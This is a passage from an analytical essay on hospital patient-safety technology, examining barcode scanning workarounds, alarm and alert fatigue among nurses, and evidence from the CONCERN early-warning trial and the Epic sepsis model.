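Skipping the scan may not have caused the extra errors. Of all the errors, 78% were omissions, meaning doses that the doctor ordered and the patient did not get, and scanning does little to prevent these. Drugs that nobody had ordered made up 8% and wrong doses 6%, and these are the errors that a scan is supposed to stop. A patient being asleep or away from the ward could easily explain both a missed dose and an irregular scan. At one of the hospitals, the procedure for such patients was to leave the medicine at the bedside, record it as given and check at two in the morning.

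Being rushed might also cause a nurse both to skip scans and to miss doses. The team planned to adjust for factors such as the ward, the time of day and the number of drugs per patient, but the list in the protocol does not include the number of patients per nurse, which was the strongest predictor of workarounds in the follow-up.

| Factor linked to more workarounds | Compared with | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
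|---|---|---|
| Six or more patients per nurse | Five or fewer | 5.61 (2.90–10.83) |
| Drug round between 6 and 10 p.m. | 6 to 10 a.m. | 3.60 (2.11–6.14) |
| Drug round between 2 and 6 p.m. | 6 to 10 a.m. | 1.60 (1.05–2.45) |
| Monday | Sunday | 2.59 (1.51–4.44) |
| Saturday | Sunday | 2.24 (1.31–3.84) |
| Wednesday | Sunday | 1.92 (1.20–3.07) |
| Less commonly used drug classes | Drugs for digestion and metabolism | 1.49 (1.05–2.11) |
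| Drug not given by mouth | Drug given by mouth | 1.28 (1.05–1.57) |

The nurse's experience, the type of ward, the patient's age and the share of medicines with a barcode made no significant difference. I would expect shortcuts on a busy evening round, but I find it hard to explain why Wednesday would be worse than Sunday when Thursday was not.

The 5.61 figure comparing heavy and light workloads may partly reflect other differences between the hospitals, such as their software. Nurses averaged four or five patients each in two of the hospitals and six or seven in the other two, and each hospital had its own software and rules.

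### Rule-breaking or bad design?

Bypassing the scanner can be seen, with some justification, as nurses breaking a safety rule. Koppel and colleagues met nurses who didn't know the hospital's policy, and others who trusted the scanner so much that they had stopped reading the label. Some of the London nurses seemed to believe that they no longer had to check expiry dates. If rule-breaking is the main problem, the hospital should train its nurses, publish scanning rates and discipline those who persist. Punishment can extend to criminal prosecution, as in 2022, when a jury convicted the Tennessee nurse RaDonda Vaught over a fatal drug mix-up.

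The other explanation is that the system's design does not fit the work, and most of the evidence here supports it. Of the workarounds in the Dutch study, 28% involved the patient's identification, typically because there was no wristband to scan. Some of those hospitals routinely attached the wristbands of short-stay surgical patients to the medication cart. As with the copied wristbands, the barcode was then not on the patient, but here management had approved the practice. New nurses did no worse than experienced ones, as they should have if inexperience or ignorance were the main cause. Koppel and colleagues found no malicious workarounds, and thought some were good for patients, such as giving an urgent drug without stopping to scan. They doubted that repeating the rules would help, and reported that changes to software and hospital policy had already reduced several workarounds, though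 they gave no figures.

If this explanation is right, the remedies are smaller carts or wireless scanners, waterproof wristbands, and a pharmacy that sends the doses doctors order. In *Bar-code/eMAR combo reduces errors*, Poon similarly argued that a project's success depends on whether leaders are willing to redesign how staff give medicines. Staffing may matter as much, since a nurse with seven patients can still be short of time when the equipment works.

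A hospital that misreads why nurses bypass scanning can make the problem worse. If managers rank nurses by scanning rate while the carts still don't fit through the doors, the easiest way for a nurse to raise her rate is to scan a copy of a patient's wristband. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 11 qualitative studies from six countries, lists such comparisons between nurses and units among the barriers to proper use.

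Kuitunen and colleagues also draw on "Just Culture", an approach to safety that distinguishes between honest mistakes, recklessness and at-risk behaviour, where someone takes a shortcut without appreciating the danger. Most workarounds seem to be at-risk behaviour. The recommended response is to remove the obstacle and whatever rewards the shortcut, and to coach the person about the risk. This is sensible, but the hospital still has to work out how much of each a case needs.

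On the ward Barakat and Franklin studied, nurses scanned 95% of the doses that had a usable barcode and missed only 12. Eleven of the 12 were injections of enoxaparin, a blood thinner, which nurses prepared in the medicines room, and four of the five nurses who gave it left the box with the barcode behind. Perhaps they did not know they could scan the box, in which case a reminder would be enough. Or perhaps carrying an empty box to the bedside was inconvenient, in which case the hospital could keep the drug in the cart. The scanning record is the same in both cases, so someone would have to ask the nurses why they left the box.

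## Why do nurses stop responding to alerts, and what helps?

On the London ward that had just started scanning, 13 of the 14 alerts did not point to a real error. A nurse who sees that ratio every shift has some reason to dismiss the next alert without reading it. Researchers call the resulting slower response alert fatigue, or alarm fatigue when the warnings come from bedside devices.

One explanation is that nurses receive more warnings than they have time to sort, so they leave some unanswered, including some they would have believed. Another is that they have learned that most warnings from a particular source are wrong, so they distrust the next one.

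The right fix depends on whether nurses ignore alerts because of overload or distrust. If overload is the cause, removing almost any alerts will help, and so will giving each nurse fewer patients. If distrust is the cause, nurses will ignore alerts that have often been wrong, even on a quiet night, so the hospital has to remove the wrong alerts in particular. The two causes are hard to separate in practice because a ward with many alerts nearly always has many wrong ones.

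### Alarms at the bedside

An adult in intensive care sets off about 820 alarms a day, or about one every two minutes, according to figures cited in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. More than 80% of alarms need no action. Ordinary wards have fewer alarms, but an even smaller share are useful. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) gives a figure of up to 152 alarms a day for each child outside intensive care, of which as few as 1% are clinically important.

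In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues put up to six small cameras in each patient's room at a children's hospital in Philadelphia to find out which alarms mattered. They recorded 36 nurses for 210 hours in 2012 and 2013 and matched the video to the monitors' logs. They classed an alarm as actionable if it was accurate and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation at the bedside.

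| Alarm | Intensive care: accurate | Intensive care: actionable | Ward: accurate | Ward: actionable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 95.4% | 1.0% | 87.2% | 0% |
| Breathing rate | 80.8% | 13.5% | 48.1% | 1.0% |
| Blood oxygen | 82.7% | 38.6% | 24.4% | 1.9% |
| All types | 75.6% | 12.9% | 38.9% | 1.0% |

The ward's heart-rate alarms were usually accurate but almost never needed action, which suggests that their limits were too tight. Three-quarters of the oxygen alarms were inaccurate, perhaps because small children don't keep still. Better sensors alone would improve the oxygen alarms but leave the heart-rate alarms much as they were.

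The researchers then timed how long nurses took to come in or look through the window when an alarm went off with no clinician in the room. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours. In intensive care, the median response time was 1.6 minutes after fewer than 30 such alarms, 6.3 minutes after 30 to 79, and 16 minutes after 80 or more. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the time by which nurses had responded to three-quarters of alarms rose from 18 minutes in the lowest group to 58 minutes in the highest.

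Distrust would produce this pattern, because the count was for one patient, so a nurse could learn that this child's monitor was unreliable. But the study was too small to adjust for workload, and some of the slow nurses may have been busy with other patients. The group with the highest count in intensive care also contained only 27 alarms.

A later study at the same hospital filmed 38 nurses and 100 children on one unit for 551 hours. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 were actionable, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's own account, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, reports that nurses responded to the actionable alarms in under a minute on average. Nurses numbed by noise would have been slow to respond to these too, so it seems that these nurses could usually predict which alarms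 mattered. However, 50 is a small number, and a good average can hide one or two long delays.

The factors associated with faster responses give some support to both overload and distrust as explanations. Nurses with only one patient responded faster, and all nurses slowed a little with each hour of the shift, which fits overload. Nurses with less than a year's experience were also faster, perhaps because they have had less time to learn that most alarms are false, though they may also be more anxious about missing something. Nurses also responded faster when no family member was at the bedside, which reflects a reasonable judgement about who was already watching the child rather than overload or distrust.

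Hospitals are adding wearable monitors, which bring continuous monitoring, and its alarms, to wards where staff used to take vital signs every few hours. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of their alerts. The effects were mostly negative in 30 studies, positive in 14 and mixed in four. Staff sometimes disabled the alarms because earlier experience had worn them out.

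### Alerts in the record

Alerts in the EHR are less noisy but also numerous. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites one study in which each critical-care patient generated about 100 alerts a day. In another, inpatient staff at a large academic health system saw 53,106 pop-up alerts a month and spent about 71 hours on them. That is an average of just under five seconds per alert, which is hardly long enough to check a dose.

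The share of these alerts that need action is harder to establish because there is no video of what happens next. Researchers usually count overrides instead, and in earlier research clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. An override can be correct, for example when the alert warns about a drug combination that the doctor knows the patient has taken for years.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied why clinicians override alerts. They used three and a half years of records from 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training who can prescribe) at primary care clinics in and around New York. The records included about 1.3 million reminders, such as one that a patient was due a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts. None of these clinicians were ward nurses, but no comparable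 study of ward nurses has this much data.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept reminders with each additional reminder they received per visit, but no less likely when they saw more patients. If that relationship holds, three more reminders per visit would cut acceptance by about two-thirds. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. About a quarter of all reminders were repeats of this kind.

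Ancker and colleagues read these results as evidence for overload, but they count uninformative alerts as part of overload, so the finding about repeats supports distrust about equally well. They suggest that clinicians may be learning to respond to alerts about as often as responding proves useful, as people do with alarms in laboratory studies. Clinicians overrode 88% of a reminder's repeats if they had overridden it the first time, and 52% if they had accepted it. Some of these repeat overrides probably don't reflect any kind of fatigue, since a patient who refused a vaccine in March may well refuse it in May.

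A third possibility is that people get used to an alert and stop noticing it. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly launched reminders, and acceptance clearly fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by then. But six is a small sample, and in an earlier trial they cite, responses to an alert about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

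Staff can also distrust alerts so much that they no longer feel fatigued by them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, one participant said the alerts in their records were so poor that staff did not rely on them, and so nobody was tired of them. A hospital that only asked staff whether alerts bothered them would wrongly conclude that the alerts on that ward were working well.

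### Fewer false alerts, more missed patients

If false alarms lead nurses to ignore correct warnings, a hospital can make the tool stricter, but it may then miss more patients who are deteriorating. For example, suppose an early warning system monitors a ward for 1,000 patient-days (one patient in hospital for one day is one patient-day), and patients deteriorate on 20 of them, or 2%. The hospital can choose between two settings.

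| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
| True alerts | 16 | 12 |
| False alerts | 98 | about 29 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 14% | 29% |
| Deteriorations missed | 4 | 8 |

The sensitive setting is as accurate as the invented tool in the earlier example, but only 14% of its alerts are right, compared with 30%, because deterioration is rarer here (2% instead of 5%). This base-rate effect is why a tool that does well in intensive care can perform worse on an ordinary ward.

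The strict setting doubles the share of alerts that are correct and removes about 69 false ones. But it also misses four more patients, or about one for every 17 false alerts avoided.

A nurse who looks after five patients for 12 hours covers two and a half patient-days. On the sensitive setting, she would see an alert roughly every three or four shifts and a correct one every 25 shifts. That is too few to overload her but enough for her to learn that the alert is usually wrong, and the volume adds up when a hospital runs a dozen such tools. Cato and colleagues, who are nurse informatics specialists, wrote that sepsis alerts interrupt nurses over patients who are clearly not at risk until the nurses ignore the alerts altogether, though they gave no figures.

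Whether the strict setting is safer depends on how nurses respond to each. If they act on half of the alerts from the sensitive setting, eight of the 20 patients get help in time. The strict setting finds only 12 patients, so nurses would have to act on more than two-thirds of its alerts to help more than eight, and a hospital can't assume that they will. The calculation also leaves out patients whose decline a nurse would have noticed without any alert. The strict setting does little harm if the four extra patients it misses mostly look ill, but a lot of harm if they look well.

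### What nurses in Timișoara intended to do

The evidence so far is mostly about monitors and reminders that follow fixed rules. Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026) studied alerts from AI tools in *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, surveying 239 nurses at a 1,140-bed hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2025. The hospital was partway through introducing AI tools that coloured patients by risk, reordered nurses' task lists and suggested text for notes. Only 47 nurses had any formal training on them.

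The nurses fell into three groups, which the researchers labelled over-trusting (26.8%), balanced (41.0%) and resistant (32.2%). A statistical program formed the groups from nurses' scores for alert fatigue, moral distress (knowing the right thing to do but feeling prevented from doing it), mental workload, sleep problems, resilience and how safe they felt speaking up in their team. The researchers checked how each group felt about AI only afterwards, so the labels can mislead. The "over-trusting" nurses were the least strained and also the most accepting of AI advice. The survey did not test whether they would follow wrong advice, which other experiments have studied separately.

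Nurses rated how likely they were to override an AI recommendation in eight written scenarios. After adjustment for the other factors, alert fatigue was most strongly associated with overriding (standardised coefficient 0.32), followed by moral distress (0.24). Nurses who scored five points higher on the alert-fatigue scale (range 12 to 60) scored on average 1.6 points higher on the override scale (range 8 to 40). Together, the factors explained about a third of the variation in override scores.

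Clej and colleagues asked nurses what they intended to do and had no logs of what they did with real alerts. A single survey also cannot show whether fatigue leads nurses to reject AI alerts or whether nurses who dislike the alerts find them more tiring. Part of the link between fatigue and intention to override may come from the wording of the questions. One item on the fatigue scale asks whether nurses dismiss on-screen alerts without fully reading them, which is close to what the override scale measures. In one scenario, the tool flags a stable patient as high-risk, so dismissing the alert could be good nursing.

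Clej and colleagues conclude that nurses' responses depend less on the technology than on workload, ethical strain and team climate. Their data can't support that comparison, because they did not know how many alerts each nurse had received or how many were correct. The survey suggests that hospitals should not assume that every nurse who resists AI alerts dislikes technology, since the nurses who resisted them were also the most tired and the least comfortable speaking up.

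### Removing alerts and adjusting alarms

The simplest remedy is to delete alerts that do no good. In a 2025 study, *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, researchers removed two kinds of prescribing alert that doctors found tiresome, totalling about 13,000 alerts a month. Doctors' prescribing did not change significantly, which suggests that the deleted alerts had little influence. This result does not show that doctors read the remaining alerts more carefully.

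Override rates can fall even when staff behave no differently. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before the hospital removed irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards, so acceptance doubled from 7% to 14%. But if pharmacists accepted seven of 100 alerts and the hospital deleted 50 that everyone ignored, they would then accept seven of 50, which is the same 14%, without changing their behaviour. A better test is whether staff respond to the same useful alert more often once the others have gone.

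The best-known remedy for bedside alarms is to set the alarm limits to suit each patient. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, reviewed nine studies published since 2020. In one, staff on an American children's unit moved the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by about 15%, and alarms that needed no action fell by up to 43%. In another, alarms increased after nurses tailored the limits, which can happen because a limit that suits a fragile patient may be tighter than the default. Ferreira and colleagues also cite a pooled analysis of many alarm programmes that found only a small overall effect on the number of alarms.

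Nurses may not be free to change an alarm limit themselves. In Philadelphia they needed a doctor's order, which is a lot of trouble for one noisy monitor. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues, 2018) reports on a program tested in a 56-bed intensive care unit. The program prompts nurses with a message when they keep silencing the same alarm, and leaves the decision about the limit to them. More than half of the nurses who took part liked it, according to a later review, *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*.

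Training has reportedly produced larger changes. After intensive care nurses received a manual on managing alarms, the number of alarms observers recorded fell from 694 to 522 and the share that were false fell from 79.5% to 48.9%, according to *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*. Effective responses, where a nurse checked the alarm and dealt with its cause or told a doctor, rose only from 38.9% to 46.9%. Because accuracy improved much more than responses did, distrust is probably not the only reason nurses fail to respond, though they may need time to notice that the alarms have improved. By these figures, true alarms also nearly doubled, from about 142 to 267. A manual is unlikely to do that, so the patients or the way observers classified the alarms probably differed between the two periods.

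*Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, a controlled study from 2026, combined a set of alarm-management habits with a reminder tool. Nurses who had the tool paused alarms before procedures, switched off unnecessary ones and adjusted limits more often than nurses on the control units. They also responded faster than they had before the study. It is unclear whether the whole package was necessary. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, found no proof that bundles of measures work better than single ones.

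### Delays and levels of urgency

A delay makes the monitor wait a few seconds before it sounds, so a reading that corrects itself in that time doesn't set off an alarm. On the Philadelphia ward, where the median response to an alarm outside the nurse's presence was almost ten minutes, an extra 15 seconds would have made almost no difference to the patient. Alarms for lethal heart rhythms should still sound immediately. None of the eight original studies in Ferreira and colleagues' review tested a delay on its own, so the case for delays here rests on reasoning rather than a measured effect.

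Sorting warnings into tiers of urgency has a similar problem. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* mentions only single-site studies showing that tiers are feasible. The Philadelphia nurses already sorted alarms for themselves, and were quickest to respond to lethal rhythms. But in the first video study, the monitor's text to the nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so a nurse two doors away could not tell whether a heart had stopped or a sensor had slipped. Adding the type of alarm to the text would be a simple form of tiering, and it would work whichever explanation of fatigue is right.

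### Sending the alarm to someone else

Some hospitals employ technicians who watch the heart monitors of many patients from one room and call the nurse when something looks wrong. This spares the nurse the false alarms, but the patient depends on the technician's attention and on the call reaching the nurse.

Technicians assigned to watch monitors can also miss alarms. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals for veterans, and its inspector general investigated a death at the hospital in Aurora, Colorado, in the spring of 2023. The patient, who was in their 60s and had a history of lung cancer, had come in with breathlessness and low oxygen. The monitor's alarm went off four times in six minutes, according to 9News' *Aurora VA patient died after technician silenced monitor alarms, report says*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient dies after employee missed clinical alarms,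 probe finds* reports that the technician missed several red alarms about the patient's oxygen, and that the patient had no pulse when clinicians arrived. Colleagues told investigators that the technician was known for changing patients' alarm settings and leaving the communication device on "do not disturb" for long periods. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Failures by Telemetry Medical Instrument Technicians and Leaders’ Response* (2024) examined both what the technicians did and how the hospital's leaders dealt with those allegations.

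At another VA hospital, in Memphis, Tennessee, a technician did not make a series of calls within the time hospital policy allowed, which delayed the emergency team. The patient died, and the VA Office of Inspector General found that the delay may have affected the outcome. It also found that the charge nurse, who runs the shift, had failed to assign a nurse to the patient or give the technician an accurate list of who was caring for whom.

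The two cases show that a hospital that moves alarms away from the bedside has to check who can change the settings, whether anyone notices when a device goes silent, and whether the list of nurses is correct for that hour. They don't prove that technicians are worse than nurses at catching alarms, because investigators don't write reports about the calls that went well.

### Effects on patients

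Missed alarms kill people. *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013), from the body that accredits most American hospitals, reports more than 560 alarm-related deaths over four years in a US Food and Drug Administration database. The Joint Commission's own database held 98 alarm-related events from January 2009 to June 2012, according to the safety organisation ECRI (2013). Eighty patients died, 13 permanently lost some function, and five needed extra care or a longer stay. Hospitals under-report such events, so the true number is higher by an unknown amount. The count also doesn't separate events caused by tired staff from those caused by faulty equipment or bad settings.

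Almost none of the remedies has been shown to prevent these deaths. Ferreira and colleagues found that the studies in their review rarely measured what happened to patients, and Ong and colleagues found little direct evidence on whether nurses watched patients any better. Evidence on patients' health is also scarce for alerts in the record. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, includes 13 randomised trials of prescribing alerts. Eight found that the alerts improved prescribing, but only three reported on patients' health. Two of those found a benefit, and researchers stopped the third early because of unintended consequences.

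Part of the reason is that alarm-related deaths are rare in any one unit. Even if the true number of deaths is many times the reported one, a single unit that counts alarms for two months before and after a change will almost certainly see no such death in either period. A trial large enough to detect a difference would need a great many hospitals. A single hospital could more easily copy the later Philadelphia study and time how long nurses take to respond to the few alarms that need them, before and after it changes the other alarms. Fewer alarms with no delay in those responses would be a real gain. Faster responses would be much better evidence of reduced fatigue than a lower alarm count alone.

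## Do early warnings of deterioration and sepsis save lives?

Alarm-related deaths are too rare on any one ward for most studies to count. Deterioration is more common, affecting about 2% of admissions to US hospitals according to *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems* (van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). Researchers can therefore test a warning on tens of thousands of patients and see how many die.

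### From a score to a treatment

An early warning score helps a patient only if somebody acts on it. When a patient is developing sepsis, the software has to give a high score while there is still time to treat him, and display it where staff will see it. A nurse then has to go to his bed and decide whether he is really getting worse. If he is, she calls a doctor or the rapid response team, a group of clinicians who come to patients in trouble anywhere in the hospital. Somebody then has to order antibiotics, fluids or a bed in intensive care, and the hospital has to deliver them. Each step has to happen quickly. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4% rise in mortality.

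Some patients are missed at each step between deterioration and treatment. In an invented example, 100 patients deteriorate and the tool flags 80. Nurses check 60 of them promptly and call a doctor for 50. The doctor comes to 35, and 25 get the right treatment in time. The tool has 80% sensitivity but has helped at most 25 patients, and some of them would have got help anyway because a nurse had already noticed they were deteriorating.

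An early warning can fail to help a patient at several steps. A correct score may arrive after the doctor has ordered antibiotics. When few patients deteriorate, most alerts are wrong, and a nurse who has learned this may dismiss a correct one. The standard treatment may not suit the patient, as when a sepsis alert prompts fluids for someone on dialysis, or intensive care may be full.

### Nurses' worry as a warning

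*Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) describes how nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before routine measurements change. Many hospitals already let nurses call the rapid response team because of worry alone. To test how often that worry is right, a Mayo Clinic team asked nurses on two medical and two surgical units to rate every patient from 0 to 4 at the start of each shift and whenever their view changed (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019, *The fifth vital sign?*). A rating of 2 or more meant that the nurse thought the patient was deteriorating.

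The nurses rated 3,185 patients over 31,159 patient-shifts and identified 492 possible deteriorations. Reviewers who did not know the ratings confirmed 380 (77%) of these deteriorations. Nurses with less than a year's experience were right 68% of the time, and more experienced nurses 79%. A patient's chance of going to intensive care was 0.15% on an average day, 2.6% after a rating of 3 or 4, and 5.8% after a rating of 4.

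These figures slightly overstate how well nurses predict deterioration. The reviewers looked only at patients whom nurses had flagged, so the 77% doesn't account for deteriorating patients the nurses missed. A worried nurse also calls for help, which can itself lead to a transfer, so the rating partly causes the outcome it predicts.

The study also recorded what happened next.

| Nurse's rating rose to | Nurse called the doctor or other prescriber | Prescriber came to the bedside |
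|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 29% |
| 3 | 97% | 38% |
| 4 | 98% | 43% |

Nurses almost always made the call, but even at the highest level of worry the prescriber came in fewer than half of cases. Some prescribers will have dealt with the problem by telephone, and the rapid response team may have gone instead, since 63% of patients with a rating of 4 had a call to that team within a day. The ratings were on paper forms outside the medical record, and nobody had explained the scale to the doctors, so they had only the nurse's phone call to go on.

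### How CONCERN works

CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs) aims to put nurses' worry on everyone's screen without asking nurses for another rating. Nurses already record their concerns throughout the EHR, but colleagues rarely read those entries, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. With a paper chart, a nurse could flag a concern by putting a coloured sheet at the front.

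The software infers nurses' worry from what they do. The supplement to the published trial, Rossetti's *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (2024), gives two examples. A nurse who is worried about a patient may take vital signs every two hours when the ward's policy calls for every six. A nurse may also hold back a scheduled dose of metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because the patient's pulse is around 60 when it is usually around 90. The software also considers the time of day, since nurses avoid waking patients at night without a reason. Every hour it processes the previous 24 hours of charting and estimates the risk of deterioration in the next 24. Its developers trained it on about 217,000 hospital stays from 2015 to 2019.

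Other systems mostly use the readings themselves. Van der Vegt and colleagues compared 12 AI deterioration systems that hospitals had put into use, and 11 of them used systolic blood pressure, pulse, breathing rate and temperature. CONCERN used none of those four values, and all 35 of its inputs came from what nurses record. It could warn earlier because a nurse may react to a pale face or slight confusion before the blood pressure falls. Its developers say it identifies patients up to 42 hours earlier than other systems.

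However, the signal depends on charting habits. Kelly Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, points out in UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* that charting habits vary between hospitals, between units and even between nurses on one unit. Nurses also chart later on hectic shifts, which may be just when a patient is getting sicker, and AI that drafts chart entries could change charting patterns further.

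Doctors and nurses see the result as a green, yellow or red marker on the patient list. The marker doesn't interrupt anyone, so it doesn't add to the pop-ups that staff dismiss, but it can't help a patient if nobody looks at the list.

### The CONCERN trial

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested CONCERN at four hospitals in two health systems in the north-eastern United States. They randomly assigned 74 units, half to show the score and half to carry on as usual. Each health system took part for a year, one from October 2020 and the other from October 2021. The analysis covers 60,893 adult hospital stays of more than a day.

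| Outcome | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 (0.37%) | 128 (0.46%) | 0.84 (0.66–1.08) |
| Average stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) |

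Rossetti and colleagues report a 35.6% lower "instantaneous" risk of death, meaning that at any given moment a patient still in hospital on a CONCERN unit was about a third less likely to die than a similar patient elsewhere. The share of patients who died in hospital was 42% lower (0.55% versus 0.95%), a bigger difference mainly because patients on CONCERN units also went home sooner and so had less time to die there. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, calculates from the same two percentages that one death was avoided for every 250 patients on wards with the system.

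The trial report also puts the reduction in length of stay at 11.2%, but its own figures (6.6 days versus 7.2, and a ratio of 0.914) work out to about 8.6%. Readmissions within 30 days did not differ, so there is no sign that hospitals sent people home too early.

### Why more transfers might mean fewer deaths

A 25% rise in unplanned transfers to intensive care is not necessarily bad, because a transfer can be the treatment that the warning was meant to prompt. Hospitals often treat these transfers as a sign that something went wrong. However, intensive care nurses look after only one or two patients each and have ventilators and drugs that raise blood pressure, so a patient transferred a day earlier may get this care before his organs fail.

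A later analysis of the trial gives this idea some support. It looked at 54 patients whose CONCERN score changed before an unplanned transfer and who later developed sepsis. Those transferred sooner after the change were less likely to die, and everyone transferred after more than 36 hours died, according to Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*. The group was small, though, and the researchers chose the question after the trial ended.

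The sizes of the two effects are harder to reconcile. Taken at face value, the adjusted ratios mean about 100 fewer deaths and about 100 more transfers to intensive care on the CONCERN units than under usual care. The extra transfers could explain the whole drop in deaths only if nearly every one saved a life, and intensive care is not that effective. Some of the benefit would have to come from transferring patients earlier who would have gone to intensive care anyway, or from better treatment on the ward.

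Part of the fall may also come from how the trial counted deaths. Rossetti and colleagues classified each hospital stay by its first event. In the CONCERN group, the deaths, transfers, sepsis cases and arrests, together with the 30,754 patients discharged alive, add up to exactly the group's total of 33,024, and the usual-care group adds up in the same way. So 0.55% and 0.95% are the shares of patients who died without an earlier transfer, arrest or sepsis. A patient who moved to intensive care and died there counts as a transfer. If CONCERN moved more dying patients to intensive care, the number of deaths in the table would fall even if none of those patients survived.

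This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because nearly all the extra transferred patients would have had to die. Lee, Cato and colleagues, in *Influence of the CONCERN Early Warning System on Unanticipated ICU Transfers*, also looked at 1,013 stays with an unplanned transfer during the trial. Patients from CONCERN units had a lower death rate and shorter stays than those from usual-care units. Earlier transfer should produce this result, but so would CONCERN units transferring some less sick patients. A count of all deaths in each group, whatever happened first, would be much more informative.

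Whatever the explanation, the extra transfers need beds. There were only about three per 1,000 stays, but Peter Liu, reviewing the trial for the website JournalFeed, thought hospitals should expand intensive care before adopting a system like this.

### How far to trust the result

Randomising whole units was sensible. If the score had appeared for only some patients on a unit, the same nurse would have looked after patients with and without it, and seeing it for some might well have changed how they watched both. But patients on one unit share staff and working practices, so the 60,893 stays provide less statistical information than they would if each patient had been assigned separately. Rossetti and colleagues allowed for this in their analysis.

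Randomly assigning units can also produce uneven groups. The usual-care group had 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group nine, and its patients had slightly more long-term illness. Adjusting for both differences and for age hardly changed the result (the unadjusted ratio for death was also 0.64). The adjustment did not include how ill patients were on arrival or whether they had Covid.

Both groups were in the same hospitals at the same time, so the pandemic cannot have created the difference as it could have in a before-and-after study. It might have exaggerated the difference, though, because overstretched wards probably miss more patients who are getting worse, which leaves more for a warning to catch. The benefit could be smaller in a well-staffed hospital.

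I worry more about which patients the trial left out. It excluded anyone whose order not to attempt resuscitation came before any of the events in the trial. Doctors often write these orders during a stay, after talking to a patient who is getting worse. If a red marker led to more of those conversations, more dying patients on CONCERN units would have dropped out of the analysis, and the recorded death rate would have fallen even if nobody lived longer. The results don't show that this happened, but the trial's design can't rule it out.

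The team also changed its analysis. The protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, describes a plan to track units over time, before and after they got the score. The researchers analysed individual stays instead because so many patients moved between units. That is a good reason for the change, and the main outcomes stayed the same.

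Replication is under way through an observational study rather than a second randomised trial. Columbia University describes a study at five health systems, funded until January 2027, that will also try the model on children and in emergency departments. A separate group applied the modelling approach to records from 208 US hospitals and found that charting patterns predict deterioration there too. In a rural hospital, the score agreed with expert chart review for 97% of 265 patients. These results make it more likely that the model can predict deterioration elsewhere, but the evidence that using it saves lives still comes from one trial in two urban health systems, run by the people who built the tool.

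### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the most widely used EHR in American hospitals, with 42% of the acute-care market in 2024 according to TechTarget. Its sepsis model came with the software, and hundreds of hospitals turned it on without a trial like CONCERN's.

Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested Epic's sepsis model on their own patients. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, covers 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of them with sepsis. The usual measure of a model's accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

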